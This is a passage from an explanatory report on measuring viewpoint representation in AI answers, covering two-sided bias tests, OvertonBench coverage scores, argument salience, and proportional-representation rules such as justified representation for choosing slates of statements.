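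The data still showed a left-right pattern. Once the researchers had labelled one side of each issue liberal and the other conservative, all the correlations between issues were positive. The averages in the table use these labels, and they show that the ordinary answers of every model except Grok pleased liberals more. But on school vouchers and hate speech, most models' answers pleased conservatives more.

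Stray and colleagues picked the 20 issues by hand and admit that their choice of sides is open to dispute. They suggest that future studies could find the most divisive issues in opinion surveys or legislative votes, and select the sides by proportional representation.

### Why designers keep choosing two

Short answers leave little room for more than two sides. If the opening and closing of a 150-word answer take 50 words, two sides get 50 words each, three get 33, and five get 20, or about one sentence. Most readers can easily compare two paragraphs, and many would find two developed arguments more useful than five single sentences.

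Testing more than two positions also takes more work. Three positions on a topic make three pairs and four make six, so Anthropic would need 4,050 pairs instead of 1,350 to compare three positions on every topic, and 8,100 to compare four. In a survey, the same number of participants would be divided among more camps, making each result less precise. Someone would also have to choose the extra positions, a step researchers avoid when they use a yes-or-no question from an old poll.

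Two-sided tests find real faults. In November 2025 they showed that Llama 4 helped the two sides unequally, and in 2026 they showed that most models' ordinary answers leaned liberal. A model that can't treat two well-known camps fairly is unlikely to do better with five. Some decisions, such as referendums, also have only two possible answers. Stanford HAI considers true neutrality impossible and recommends practical approximations. Two-sided tests are a reasonable place to start on familiar, polarised topics.

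They are much weaker on the city's traffic. Pollsters haven't been asking that question for 30 years, the residents-only plan may have more support than either extreme, and the council needs advice before it has decided which options it is choosing between. If companies keep tuning their models against pairs, the models may also learn to give every question two sides, including questions that nobody has yet divided that way. None of the published studies tests whether this happens.

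The PARETO data could help show where two sides are too few. Participants also rated the statement "This AI response includes my view", and the balanced answers averaged above 0.60 with both camps. That average can hide a sizeable group whose view was missing. The team released the ratings with written comments, so other researchers could find the people who chose a side, read a balanced answer and still didn't see their view in it, and then look at their comments.

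## Finding the sides in people's answers: OvertonBench

The PARETO researchers used a survey question to sort people into two camps on each issue. Another approach is to let people answer in their own words and look for the camps afterwards. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for 60 questions, then tested how many of the resulting viewpoints eight AI models represented. They call the test OvertonBench, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

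Both studies put the same question about gun control to Americans, word for word. PARETO had two sides for it, and OvertonBench found six.

### How votes turn into sides

The team recruited 1,208 English speakers in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of the 60 questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. For every question, they did three things:

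1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read the eight models' answers in random order and rated, from 1 to 5, how fully each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

A program then grouped the respondents by their votes, using a method adapted from Polis, an online platform for consulting large numbers of people. As a small example, six residents vote on three statements about the city's traffic:

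| Resident | "Ban all private cars" | "Let residents drive in" | "Let everyone drive in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida, Jon | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Kim, Lea | disagree | agree | disagree |
| Max, Ned | disagree | agree | agree |

A survey that asked only about a ban would put Kim, Lea, Max and Ned on the same side. The third statement separates them and makes the residents-only position its own side.

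The program counts "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "neutral" as 0, and compares two people only on statements that both voted on. It starts a new group when someone is too far from all the existing ones, and merges groups that are nearly alike. The settings determine how far is too far, so the researchers tried 54 combinations, five times each, and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette score, which is high when people are close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. In the example, three groups would score best. If the settings allowed only two, the program would merge Kim and Lea with Max and Ned.

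An earlier version of the study sorted people as liberal, conservative or neutral. Elinor Poole-Dayan, the first author, found these categories too coarse and wanted participants to define the groups themselves. The groups had to be fine enough to capture minority views, but not so fine that a majority view would split into several and dominate the score. An AI model could have sorted the written statements instead, but the test might then have inherited that model's biases.

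### The coverage formula

An answer covers a group if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. If a question has *k* groups and an answer covers *c* of them, then

coverage = *c* / *k*

A weighted version counts people instead of groups:

weighted coverage = people in the covered groups / all people who answered the question

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions, and the maximum is 1.

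On gun control, about 61% of participants belonged to a group that wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. About 5% belonged to a group that accepted some regulation but also affirmed gun rights. An answer that covers these two groups and misses the other four has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66. Poole-Dayan and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case, but the scores match those of OpenAI's o4-mini on the question. The other seven models scored zero because none of the six groups felt mostly represented by their answers.

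The two versions can differ much more. On a poster about the study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the example of a question about carbon emissions, on which 49 people want strict rules, eight want none, and three want rules balanced against economic costs. o4-mini covered only the group of 49, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick covered only the group of three. Both models have a coverage of 0.33, but o4-mini's weighted coverage is 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick's is 0.05.

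### What the eight models scored

The models' scores, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 (rounded down). Fifteen of the questions were political and came from Model Slant, a 2025 study of political bias. The other 45, on topics such as family, work and religion, came from an international collection called PRISM.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political | 45 everyday |
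|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Most of the overall differences between models are small enough to be chance, and only Gemma 3 was reliably below the average. The choice of questions matters more, since DeepSeek V3 came last on politics and first on everyday life. o4-mini came first in an earlier workshop version by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 people and 30 questions. It still leads on the political questions in the larger study, so it probably lost first place because of the added topics, not the new way of grouping people.

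If a group counts as covered when any of the eight models' answers satisfied it, the score rises to 0.687, which still leaves nearly a third of the groups unrepresented by any model. The weighted scores are also surprisingly low. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, with 0.530. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may share a view but disagree about whether an answer represents it.

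All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The project's website still gives the number of models assessed as eight. The paper also estimates scores on the political questions for three later models, all from 2025: 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. For these estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted how each participant would have rated the new answers, based on the participant's statement and ratings of other answers. When the researchers tested this method on the original eight models, its ranking agreed well with the human one (a correlation of 0.88), but it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10. That error is larger than the gap between most neighbours in the table, so the estimates are a rough guide at best. They show no clear progress, since o4-mini remains ahead of all three later models.

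### Why better coverage can look like bias

The Model Slant study, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, had asked people to compare models' answers for political slant. Seven models and all 15 political questions appear in both studies. People tended to see models that covered more viewpoints as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. o4-mini had the best coverage of the seven, and Model Slant ranks it second most slanted of all the models it compared.

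Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that a model can appear neutral when it gives one centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views, and can appear biased when it brings up several views. If they're right, a company that tunes a model to look neutral may be training it to leave out minority views.

The rating threshold may be another explanation. A careful answer that all six groups rate at 3.5 gets zero coverage, while a one-sided answer that pleases one group and annoys the other five gets 0.17. On carbon emissions, o4-mini got its points by arguing for strict rules, which pleased the people who wanted them. This counts as coverage, but most people wouldn't call it representing several viewpoints. Each camp's average approval of PARETO's balanced answers was equivalent to about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people rated representation as they rated approval, those answers would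 have covered neither camp.

The correlation is also weak evidence by itself, because with only seven models, chance would produce one at least this strong more than a third of the time. The two goals could plausibly conflict, and developers should measure both, but the size of any trade-off is unknown.

### What the designer still decides

The six positions on guns came from people's answers, not from the research team. This improves on choosing two positions from an old poll, but the team still made several choices that affected which sides emerged.

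The wording of the questions affects which sides the program finds. The carbon question asks whether the government should enforce strict regulations or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy, which sets economic growth against climate policy. A participant could write that a carbon tax would work better than regulation, but most people will answer the question as asked, and the program can only find disagreements that appear in the statements and votes.

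After a pilot study with 100 people, the team dropped half of Model Slant's 30 questions, partly because some produced near-consensus or seemed unimportant to participants. It also dropped questions on which people of all political identities overwhelmingly chose the neutral answer over the liberal and conservative ones. Those people may have had no opinion, or they may have had a clear opinion that fitted neither side. If most residents of the city wanted the residents-only plan, a pilot that offered "ban cars", "let everyone drive" and "neutral" could easily lead researchers to drop the question.

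A view can appear only if someone in the sample holds it. A view held by one person in 100 has a 55% chance of being missing from a random sample of 60 people. For a view held by one in 20, the chance is about 5%. Someone also has to decide whom to sample from, for example whether a survey about the city's traffic should include commuters.

The first participants had no one else's statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For political questions, these came from the pilot study. For each everyday question, an OpenAI model wrote eight statements imitating the style and values of different people in the pilot, so an AI system helped to determine what people first agreed or disagreed with. Participants also saw only some of the statements. A political question ended up with about 70, and two late participants who each voted on ten at random would have only one or two in common,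 which is little evidence for deciding whether they belong in the same group.

### When one person is a side

The number of groups ranged from three on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers. Americans probably don't have six times as many views on the second subject as on the first. The figures depend partly on the settings, some of which allowed groups with a single member.

On the carbon question, for example, the poster shows three groups, but the paper's detailed results list four, and the weighted scores imply that the fourth was one person. Counting that person as a group lowers o4-mini's coverage from 0.33 to 0.25. On gay conversion therapy, o4-mini covered five of 13 groups and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two. But the groups o4-mini covered contained 87% of the participants and Claude's contained 82%, a difference of three people.

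One odd set of votes is weak evidence that a separate viewpoint exists, even though a single person can have a view worth hearing and the 60 participants stand for a much larger public. The researchers checked their groups by comparing votes within and between them. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the program had used the same votes to form the groups, so some difference was inevitable. A stricter check would hide some votes, form the groups from the rest, and see whether the groups predict the hidden ones.

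Splitting a large group would change the scores too. Suppose different settings divided the 61% who want stricter gun laws into three groups, over licences, background checks and weapon bans, and o4-mini's answer satisfied all three. The same answer's coverage would then rise from 2/6 (0.33) to 4/8 (0.50).

Weighting by size removes this effect and makes one-person groups almost irrelevant, but it also means a model can ignore minorities with little effect on its score. Wu and Bodhwani argue that the right weights depend on the purpose. Someone estimating public opinion needs each group's real share, whereas a tool for deliberation may give neglected views more prominence. They ask researchers to state which purpose they have. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report both versions, so readers can choose between them, but a company can also cite whichever score is higher.

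### Other reference lists

Some researchers take the viewpoints from existing text instead of votes. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took them from Kialo, a debating website where users post claims for and against a proposal. The researchers mixed several opinions into one paragraph and asked models to count them, and the models tended to count too many. A model that lists the sides itself might make the same mistake by presenting one position as two. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped sentences from readers' book reviews by meaning. Some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but rarer ones remained underrepresented.

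Models score much higher when they are tested against a list of values than against a list of opinion groups. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested whether models mention the relevant values in medical decisions, and reports an average coverage of 0.86. Naming a value takes only a few words, which is easier than writing an answer in which a group of people recognise their own view, so the higher score doesn't mean that models are twice as balanced about medicine as about politics. The same models scored only 0.62 on a measure of how much emphasis they gave the values, weighted by physicians' priorities.

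An answer can also score high on coverage by including as many viewpoints as possible. Wu and Bodhwani would therefore combine coverage with validity, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people support. If an answer presents six viewpoints and three of them are on a reference list of four, its coverage is 75% but its validity is 50%.

### Which arguments survive in a short answer

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (November 2026) study emphasis in political and social debates by measuring which arguments a model includes, which it keeps when space is short, and how many words it gives them.

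The researchers used an existing list of 243 key points on 28 topics, including homeschooling, school uniforms and capital punishment. Eight models, ranging from the older GPT-4o to newer ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, answered a neutral question on each topic with word limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000, and with no limit. The researchers ran each combination five times in July and August 2026 and collected 6,645 answers after a few refusals. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer asserted a key point, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Its verdicts agreed with those of two human annotators slightly better than the annotators agreed with each other.

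No model asserted more than 58.4% of the key points on average, even when allowed 1,000 words. A typical topic has nine key points, so the best result is about five. Answers of 100 to 150 words covered between 32% and 40%. Differences in coverage between models came mostly from answer length. At the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881 words on average and Grok 4 only 280, but their coverage was similar when their answers were about the same length.

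Short answers could include more, since nine claims of ten words each would fit into 90 words. The models instead developed a few arguments and used about a third of their words for introductions, transitions and conclusions. A model that writes this way has to choose which arguments to include.

The researchers sorted most of the topics along a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, or an economic one, from left to right. Under tight word limits, every model favoured libertarian over authoritarian arguments and left-wing over right-wing ones. In longer answers, every model also gave the favoured arguments more space. The list itself contained slightly more libertarian and left-wing points, but the lean mostly persisted after the researchers allowed for this. The main exception was Grok 4, whose economic lean was too small to distinguish clearly from the list's own. Only nine topics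 had an economic side, so the economic results are less certain for every model.

The order and tone of the answers added to the lean. On social topics, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. Answers dismissed their opening argument 9.6% of the time when it was authoritarian and 2.0% of the time when it was libertarian. An answer can therefore mention both sides and still favour one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did not assess whether the favoured arguments were better, so the lean does not prove that the answers were unfair.

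### The debater who fixed the sides

The people who built the list asked crowd workers to write short arguments on each topic. A professional debater then wrote up to seven key points for each side. The debater therefore decided what counted as an argument, and the topic statements had already fixed the number of sides at two. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that they measure emphasis relative to this list, not to every possible argument.

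The list is sensible, but it shows how much one author's judgement matters. It has six points for making assisted suicide a crime and four against. An adviser that gave every point equal space would devote 60% of its answer to the case for making it a crime. Two of the four points against are that assisted suicide reduces suffering and that the terminally ill would benefit from it. Many people would call these one argument, and a model that made it only once could be marked as missing a point.

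The entry on capital punishment covers only two positions, with five reasons to abolish the death penalty and five to keep it. A model that suggested keeping the law but suspending executions would get no credit for the suggestion.

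## Choosing a fair slate by rule: proportional representation of views

OvertonBench found 19 opinion groups on one of its questions, and a short answer has no room for 19 views. Designers of elections face a similar problem, since a committee has too few seats to represent every view. In 2017 Haris Aziz and colleagues proposed justified representation, a minimum standard for electing committees. Researchers have since applied it to slates of statements, treating each statement as a candidate and each person who agrees with it as a voter who approves of that candidate.

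### When a group earns a place

Suppose *n* people vote on a pool of statements and a slate has *k* places, one for every *n*/*k* people. The slate satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least *n*/*k* people approve the same statement, at least one of them approves a statement on the slate.

Suppose that, of 100 residents, 50 want no private cars in the city centre, 30 want it open to everyone and 20 want to admit only residents and deliveries. Each camp has written several statements that all its members approve and nobody else does. If an adviser fills five places with the most popular statements, the camp of 50 gets all five and the other 50 residents get none. Under justified representation, a group needs only 100/5 = 20 people to be entitled to a place, so every camp must have at least one statement on the slate.

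With four places, a group needs 25 people to be guaranteed one, so the camp of 20 loses its guarantee. The adviser may still include it, but a slate with three statements against cars and one for an open centre would also satisfy the rule. Even with five places, the camp can lose its guarantee if the adviser starts counting 100 commuters, none of whom share the camp's view.

| People counted | Places | Group size that earns a place | Residents' camps large enough on their own |
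|---|---|---|---|
| 100 residents | 5 | 20 | 50, 30 and 20 |
| 100 residents | 4 | 25 | 50 and 30 |
| 100 residents and 100 commuters | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 residents and 100 commuters | 10 | 20 | 50, 30 and 20 |

The result also depends on which statements are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains only two versions of the residents-only plan, one with deliveries all day and one with deliveries only at night. If 12 of the 20 approve the first and the other eight approve the second, neither has the 20 supporters it needs. Adding a statement that all 20 could accept would restore their claim to a place on the slate.

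The power to choose the sides therefore moves to whoever sets the number of places, the population and the pool. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026), an overview of the algorithms that online deliberation needs, treats the size of the slate as fixed before the selection begins. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that it isn't always clear whom to count, for instance all users of a platform or only those who saw a post. These choices are still easier to supervise than a hand-picked list of sides, because there are only three of them and a developer could publish them before knowing which positions they will help.

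The rule also has an advantage over opinion clustering because nobody has to divide people into groups first. Any large enough set of people who approve a common statement counts, whatever their party, age or income. But its guarantee is weak. If just one member of the camp of 20 also approves a statement against cars, the remaining 19 are too few to qualify for a statement of their own.

### Letting a language model write the statements

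A language model can add the missing sentence to the pool. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use one for two tasks. It writes new statements for a given set of people, and it predicts from each person's own words how much they would agree with any statement. For 100 people and five statements, the procedure works like this:

1. The model looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people would be as high as possible.
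2. It predicts everyone's rating of that statement, and the procedure assigns the statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest.
3. The procedure sets those 20 people aside and repeats the first two steps with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

The choice of the 20th-highest rating matters because a model that maximised the single highest rating could write a statement that delighted one person and nobody else. If it maximised the lowest of all 100 ratings, it would produce statements that nobody minded much, which tend to be vague.

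In the city, this procedure would produce two statements for the camp of 50 and one for each of the other camps. That leaves ten people who want no cars and ten who want an open centre. The fifth statement has to represent both groups, so it will probably be a weak compromise. This is a disadvantage of assigning the same number of people to every statement when the camps don't divide evenly.

The procedure guarantees a stronger standard, balanced justified representation. Each statement must be assigned to an equal share of the people, here 20. The standard is violated if 20 or more people would all reach some level of agreement with the same alternative statement but all fall below that level with the statements assigned to them.

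To prove this, suppose 20 people would all rate some alternative at 4 out of 5 or higher. Just before the procedure first assigns one of them to a statement, all 20 are still available, so the model could have chosen their alternative, whose 20th-highest rating is at least 4. The statement it chose must do at least as well, so everyone assigned to it, including that member of the group, rates it at 4 or higher. The 20 therefore can't all be assigned statements they rate below 4.

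This guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those in a pool. But it requires the model to always find the best statement and predict every rating correctly, which no real model does. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up, extends the theory to approximately correct answers and to slates with a limit on their total length. The length limit would suit an AI adviser, whose answers are usually constrained by the number of words rather than the number of statements.

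Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on abortion policy. They asked 100 US residents for their opinions in free text and used the model to turn these into five statements. They then matched each statement to a fifth of a new sample of 100 people. Of the new sample, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale.

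Using new people for the second survey was a good check, since a slate that merely repeated the first group's wording might not have suited them. But most Americans already have a view on abortion and know the usual arguments. The result is weaker evidence about a question like the city's traffic, where people may not know what they think until they have seen the options.

### Comments about campus protests

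Revel and colleagues tested justified representation on comments Americans wrote about campus protests. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 people each on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on other people's. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected eight comments in three ways: by total approval, by approval across political groups, and by a program that scores the text for qualities such as respect and reasoning. They then repeated each selection, this time requiring justified representation.

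| How comments were ranked | People with no comment they approve, without the rule | The same, with the rule | Loss in the ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Qualities of the text | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

Ranking by approval across political groups is a popular way to find common ground, but it can favour moderates and leave out everyone else, so a separate rule for representation is still needed. Revel and colleagues give an example in which a platform with six users chooses the three comments with the most cross-party approval, and all three please the same two people. The other four users form two pairs, each with a comment they both like, but neither comment is selected.

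In theory, with eight places to fill, the rule could reduce the selected comments' cross-party approval to an eighth of what it would otherwise be. The actual losses were small because two comments or fewer satisfied the rule on every question, which left at least six places to fill by score. Small losses would be less likely where opinion is split into many separate groups.

Nobody had voted on all the comments, so the researchers relied on Remesh's predictions of how each person would have voted. If those predictions overstate how often people agree with comments, the slates are less representative than they appear in the table. The researchers also reranked old comments without showing the new slates to anyone, so the study did not test whether the participants would have felt better represented.

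### Questions for the experts

In a deliberative poll, members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and then put questions to a panel of experts. There is time for only a few questions, and a moderator usually picks them. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) checked how well moderators had chosen the questions for 12 panels from three deliberations, one about American elections and two about AI.

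They scored each slate by the largest group of people who would all have been better served by the same omitted question. The score is that group's size divided by *n*/*k*. A slate scoring below 1 satisfies justified representation, and a score of 2 means that a group large enough for two places was neglected.

The researchers compared the moderators' slates with random slates and with slates written by GPT-4o, which they asked for questions summarising all those submitted. They also had a program search the participants' own questions for the slate with the lowest possible score.

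| How the slate was chosen | Panels that failed, out of 12 | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 6 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| At random, average of 100 slates | 12 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 3 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| Program's choice of participants' questions | 0 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

The moderators did worse than chance on three panels. The worst of these had 293 submitted questions and 11 places, so about 27 people were enough to earn a place, yet a group of about 60 got none. GPT-4o's average slate beat the moderator's on ten panels and lost on two. Its best slate beat the program's on three panels, tied on three and lost on six, so new wording sometimes did better than the participants' own but often did worse.

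The slates in the last two rows should score well, because the researchers chose them by the same score that the table reports. The moderators didn't have this score, and they may reasonably have cared about other things, such as whether a question was clear or whether the experts could answer it.

The scores also depend on a guess about what people wanted. Each submitted question stands for one voter, and the researchers assumed that this voter would prefer questions closer in meaning to their own, as measured by a language model. When they tested such measures on pairs of questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates, the measures rated a duplicate pair as more similar than a non-duplicate pair about 87% of the time.

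Similarity is a sensible guide for choosing questions to put to experts. A supporter and an opponent of a car ban may both ask what it would cost the shops, and one answer will serve them both. Similarity would be much riskier for choosing positions. "Ban cars" and "don't ban cars" share a topic and most of their words, so an adviser that relied on similarity might count one as representing people who hold the other.

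The method is related to proportional clustering, which treats *n* people as points on a map and chooses *k* centres so that no group of *n*/*k* people would all be closer to the same unchosen centre than to any chosen one. Ordinary clustering doesn't guarantee this, and may assign several centres to a few scattered people and only one to a large crowd.

The small groups had also ranked their questions before the panel, so a concern that interested only one member of each group could have had little chance. If 40 people shared a concern but were spread over 40 groups, they might all have been outvoted. An audit of the final slate can't detect this if the pool contains only the questions that the groups put forward.

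Moderators can now run the audit themselves because the researchers built it into Stanford's online deliberation platform. The platform had served over 30,000 participants by the end of 2025, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. It can summarise a large set of questions minutes after the groups finish, and it shows the moderator which participants asked something similar. Such summaries need to be checked for whether they represent the people who contributed, as well as for accuracy. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, points out that existing checks on AI summaries concentrate on the quality of the output rather than on representation.

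### No rule wins on every measure

In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several selection rules on six of the questions about protests. They measured how many people approved of none of the opinions on the slate, whether any selected opinion appealed to all political groups, how much of the range of opinion the slate covered, and how many of its entries were near-duplicates.

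Choosing the most popular opinions left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Popular opinions tend to have the same supporters, so a second one adds few new people. Rules based on justified representation left far fewer people unrepresented on slates of two or three opinions, which is about as many as a short AI answer can explain. On somewhat longer slates, a rule that spread its choices over the range of opinion sometimes represented more people, although it guarantees nothing to any group. Selecting for cross-party agreement was best at finding opinions everyone could accept.

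The differences were clear mainly on the two questions where people disagreed most. On the other four, five opinions picked at random left fewer than one person in 20 without an opinion they approved, so a complicated selection rule adds little there. The findings also held on data from an online citizens' assembly in Britain, where the researchers had participants' actual votes and did not need predictions.

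### People or ideas

All these rules count supporters, following PARETO's principle of representing people rather than ideas. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of people who disagree, and only people can give or withhold trust. Counting supporters also means the developer doesn't have to judge which ideas are good enough to include.

Justified representation can include a good position that few people hold yet, but only if enough people see it. Suppose one resident proposes a charge for driving into the centre that rises and falls with air pollution. A survey of existing opinions would find one supporter. Under justified representation, the plan would qualify if 20 of the 100 residents approved it, even if the others had never thought of it before. But residents who vote on only a few of several hundred statements may never see it.

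Even people who see a plan may reject a one-sentence version that they would support after hearing the case for it. Making that case is part of an adviser's job, but under such a rule the adviser does so only for positions that already have enough support. Hafid and colleagues acknowledge that rules based on justified representation can ignore a very novel but unpopular opinion.

An adviser could reserve a place for a new idea, chosen by experts or by lot. In the city, that would leave four of the five places for the proportional rule, and a group would need 25 members instead of 20 to earn one. The camp of 20 would lose its guarantee of a place to make room for a plan with one supporter. That seems reasonable if the answer is meant to help the council find options early on, but much harder to defend if it is a guide to a referendum.

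### Near-copies of the same position

An earlier section showed that a camp can gain space by splitting one side into several. Justified representation limits this because it gives places to groups of people, not statements. If the camp of 50 adds ten rewordings of "no private cars" to the pool, it still has only 50 members, so the other two camps keep their guaranteed places.

The reworded copies can still fill the places that the rule leaves free. With five places and three camps, one statement for each camp satisfies the rule. If the adviser fills the last two places by popularity, both go to reworded copies from the camp of 50, which then has three of the five places. Balanced justified representation is stricter. It assigns 20 people to each statement, so the camp of 50 has enough members for two statements and half of a third.

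Hafid and colleagues go further and try to keep near-copies off the slate. They treat two statements as near-copies if almost the same people approve and disapprove of both. When filling a free place, their rule avoids near-copies of statements already chosen, unless this would take away a place that a large group has earned. On small slates, this rule produced the best combination of proportional representation and variety.

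Comparing votes avoids having a program interpret the text, but it can merge positions that differ in their reasons. Residents who want cars out for cleaner air may vote exactly like those who want them out to reduce accidents. The rule would then treat the two statements as copies, although a reader who cares about only one of these reasons would learn something from seeing both. Someone also has to decide how similar the votes must be, and a loose enough threshold would treat most statements in the pool as copies.

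The same problem arises when companies train models. Developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang showed that adding near-copies of one answer to the training data can change how a standard version of this method rates quite different answers, even though nobody's preferences have changed. They proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. This makes the result depend less on how many answers of each kind happen to be in the data, but it can't add a kind that is missing.

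### A rule that any voter can recompute

A proportional slate may still look arbitrary to someone whose view isn't on it. If a language model wrote the statements and predicted who would support them, that person can't repeat the calculation. In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) consider such a system unsuitable for binding votes, however well it chooses. They compare this to the secret ballot, which people don't defend by claiming that it measures opinion more accurately than a show of hands.

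They set seven conditions for any program that selects arguments for voters. The same inputs must always give the same slate, and an argument's score may depend only on that argument and a small, specified set of others. The program may not consider an argument's author or content. Anyone must be able to reconstruct an old slate and trace each part of a score to public records. Voters must be able to adjust the settings themselves.

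The paper's own rule needs only arithmetic. People post arguments for or against a motion, endorse one when they vote, and can mark an argument as supporting or answering another. An argument's score is its own endorsements plus a fraction of the endorsements of the arguments it supports or answers. The example is a plan to extend night buses to a city's outer districts. With the fraction set at one half, the arguments in favour score as follows.

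| Argument for the extension | Own endorsements | Supports or answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers are stranded after 23:00 | 46 | – | 46 |
| Night buses reduce drink-driving crashes | 31 | answers "depot noise" (9) | 35.5 |
| The city can use its existing vehicles | 12 | answers "schools need the money" (39) | 31.5 |
| Most shift workers have low incomes | 4 | supports the first argument (46) | 27 |
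| Fewer cars at night means lower emissions | 3 | – | 3 |

A voter with room for two arguments sees the ones about shift workers and drink-driving. If that voter cares more about replies to the other side and counts the endorsements of answered arguments in full, the argument about existing vehicles rises to 51 and takes first place. Both slates are correct, and anyone can check them by hand.

To test the rule, Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulated polls, usually with 1,000 artificial voters. A typical poll ended with about 50 arguments on each side, drawn from 30 different reasons, and each voter saw 20 arguments per side. The table compares the rule with a random choice of arguments, both in an honest poll and in one where a quarter of the voters flood it with near-identical arguments.

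| | Rule, honest poll | Random, honest poll | Rule, flooded poll | Random, flooded poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons covered by all 20 arguments | 82% | 82% | 37% | 44% |
| Reasons covered by the first five | 47% | 45% | 32% | 19% |
| Share of the highest possible endorsements | 76% | 49% | 55% | 17% |

In an honest poll, the full slate covered no more reasons than a random slate. Any 20 of 50 arguments will include most of the reasons, and most of the reasons the slate missed had not yet been posted when the early voters arrived. Even a program that read every argument and chose for variety would have covered only about three percentage points more, so using a rule that people can check gives up little coverage.

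In a flooded poll, the random choice covered more reasons overall, because the attackers' endorsements had no effect on it. The published rule was better for anyone who stopped reading after a few arguments. It also defended against the flood by giving less weight to links that few separate people had made. Without this defence, coverage would have fallen to about 22%. The paper's abstract gives milder figures for the same attack, 44% with the defence and 34% without. About four fifths of the damage came from the similarity of the attackers' arguments and a fifth from their number, which is further evidence that near-copies seriously threaten any slate.

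### What simulated voters can show

The artificial voters choose which arguments to endorse by comparing each argument's wording with a short text about their own position, and their views never change. The simulations can therefore show how the formula responds to a given pattern of endorsements, but not whether real voters would produce that pattern or make better decisions after reading the slate.

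When 70% of new arguments gave no valid reason for their side, the rule covered 58% of the genuine reasons, compared with 51% for a random choice. This advantage depends heavily on voters recognising empty arguments, because the rule doesn't assess what the arguments say. The artificial voters did recognise them, giving an average of about 11 endorsements to arguments with a genuine reason and 1.4 to those with none. Syed and colleagues warn that the advantage would disappear if people endorsed slogans as readily as reasons.

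The simulations also assume that nobody can vote twice or invent extra voters. If that assumption failed, attackers could create as many endorsements as they liked. But the argument for a checkable rule doesn't depend on the simulations, because a voter can recompute a score whether or not the slate is good.

The rule also isn't proportional, because it picks the arguments with the highest scores. A large group can therefore fill one side's slate, just as the camp of 50 filled all five places. Syed and colleagues haven't examined whether the rule disadvantages minority positions. A voter could also recompute the result of a proportional rule if the votes were public and the steps simple enough, but not for the version in which a language model writes the statements. An AI adviser could use a published rule to pick the arguments and then explain them in its own words. The voter could then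 check the selection but not the wording.

The motion also fixes the sides before anyone posts an argument. If it proposes banning private cars from the centre, supporters of the residents-only plan have to share the 20 "against" places with drivers who want no restrictions.

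## Stakeholder mapping: can it find the missing sides?

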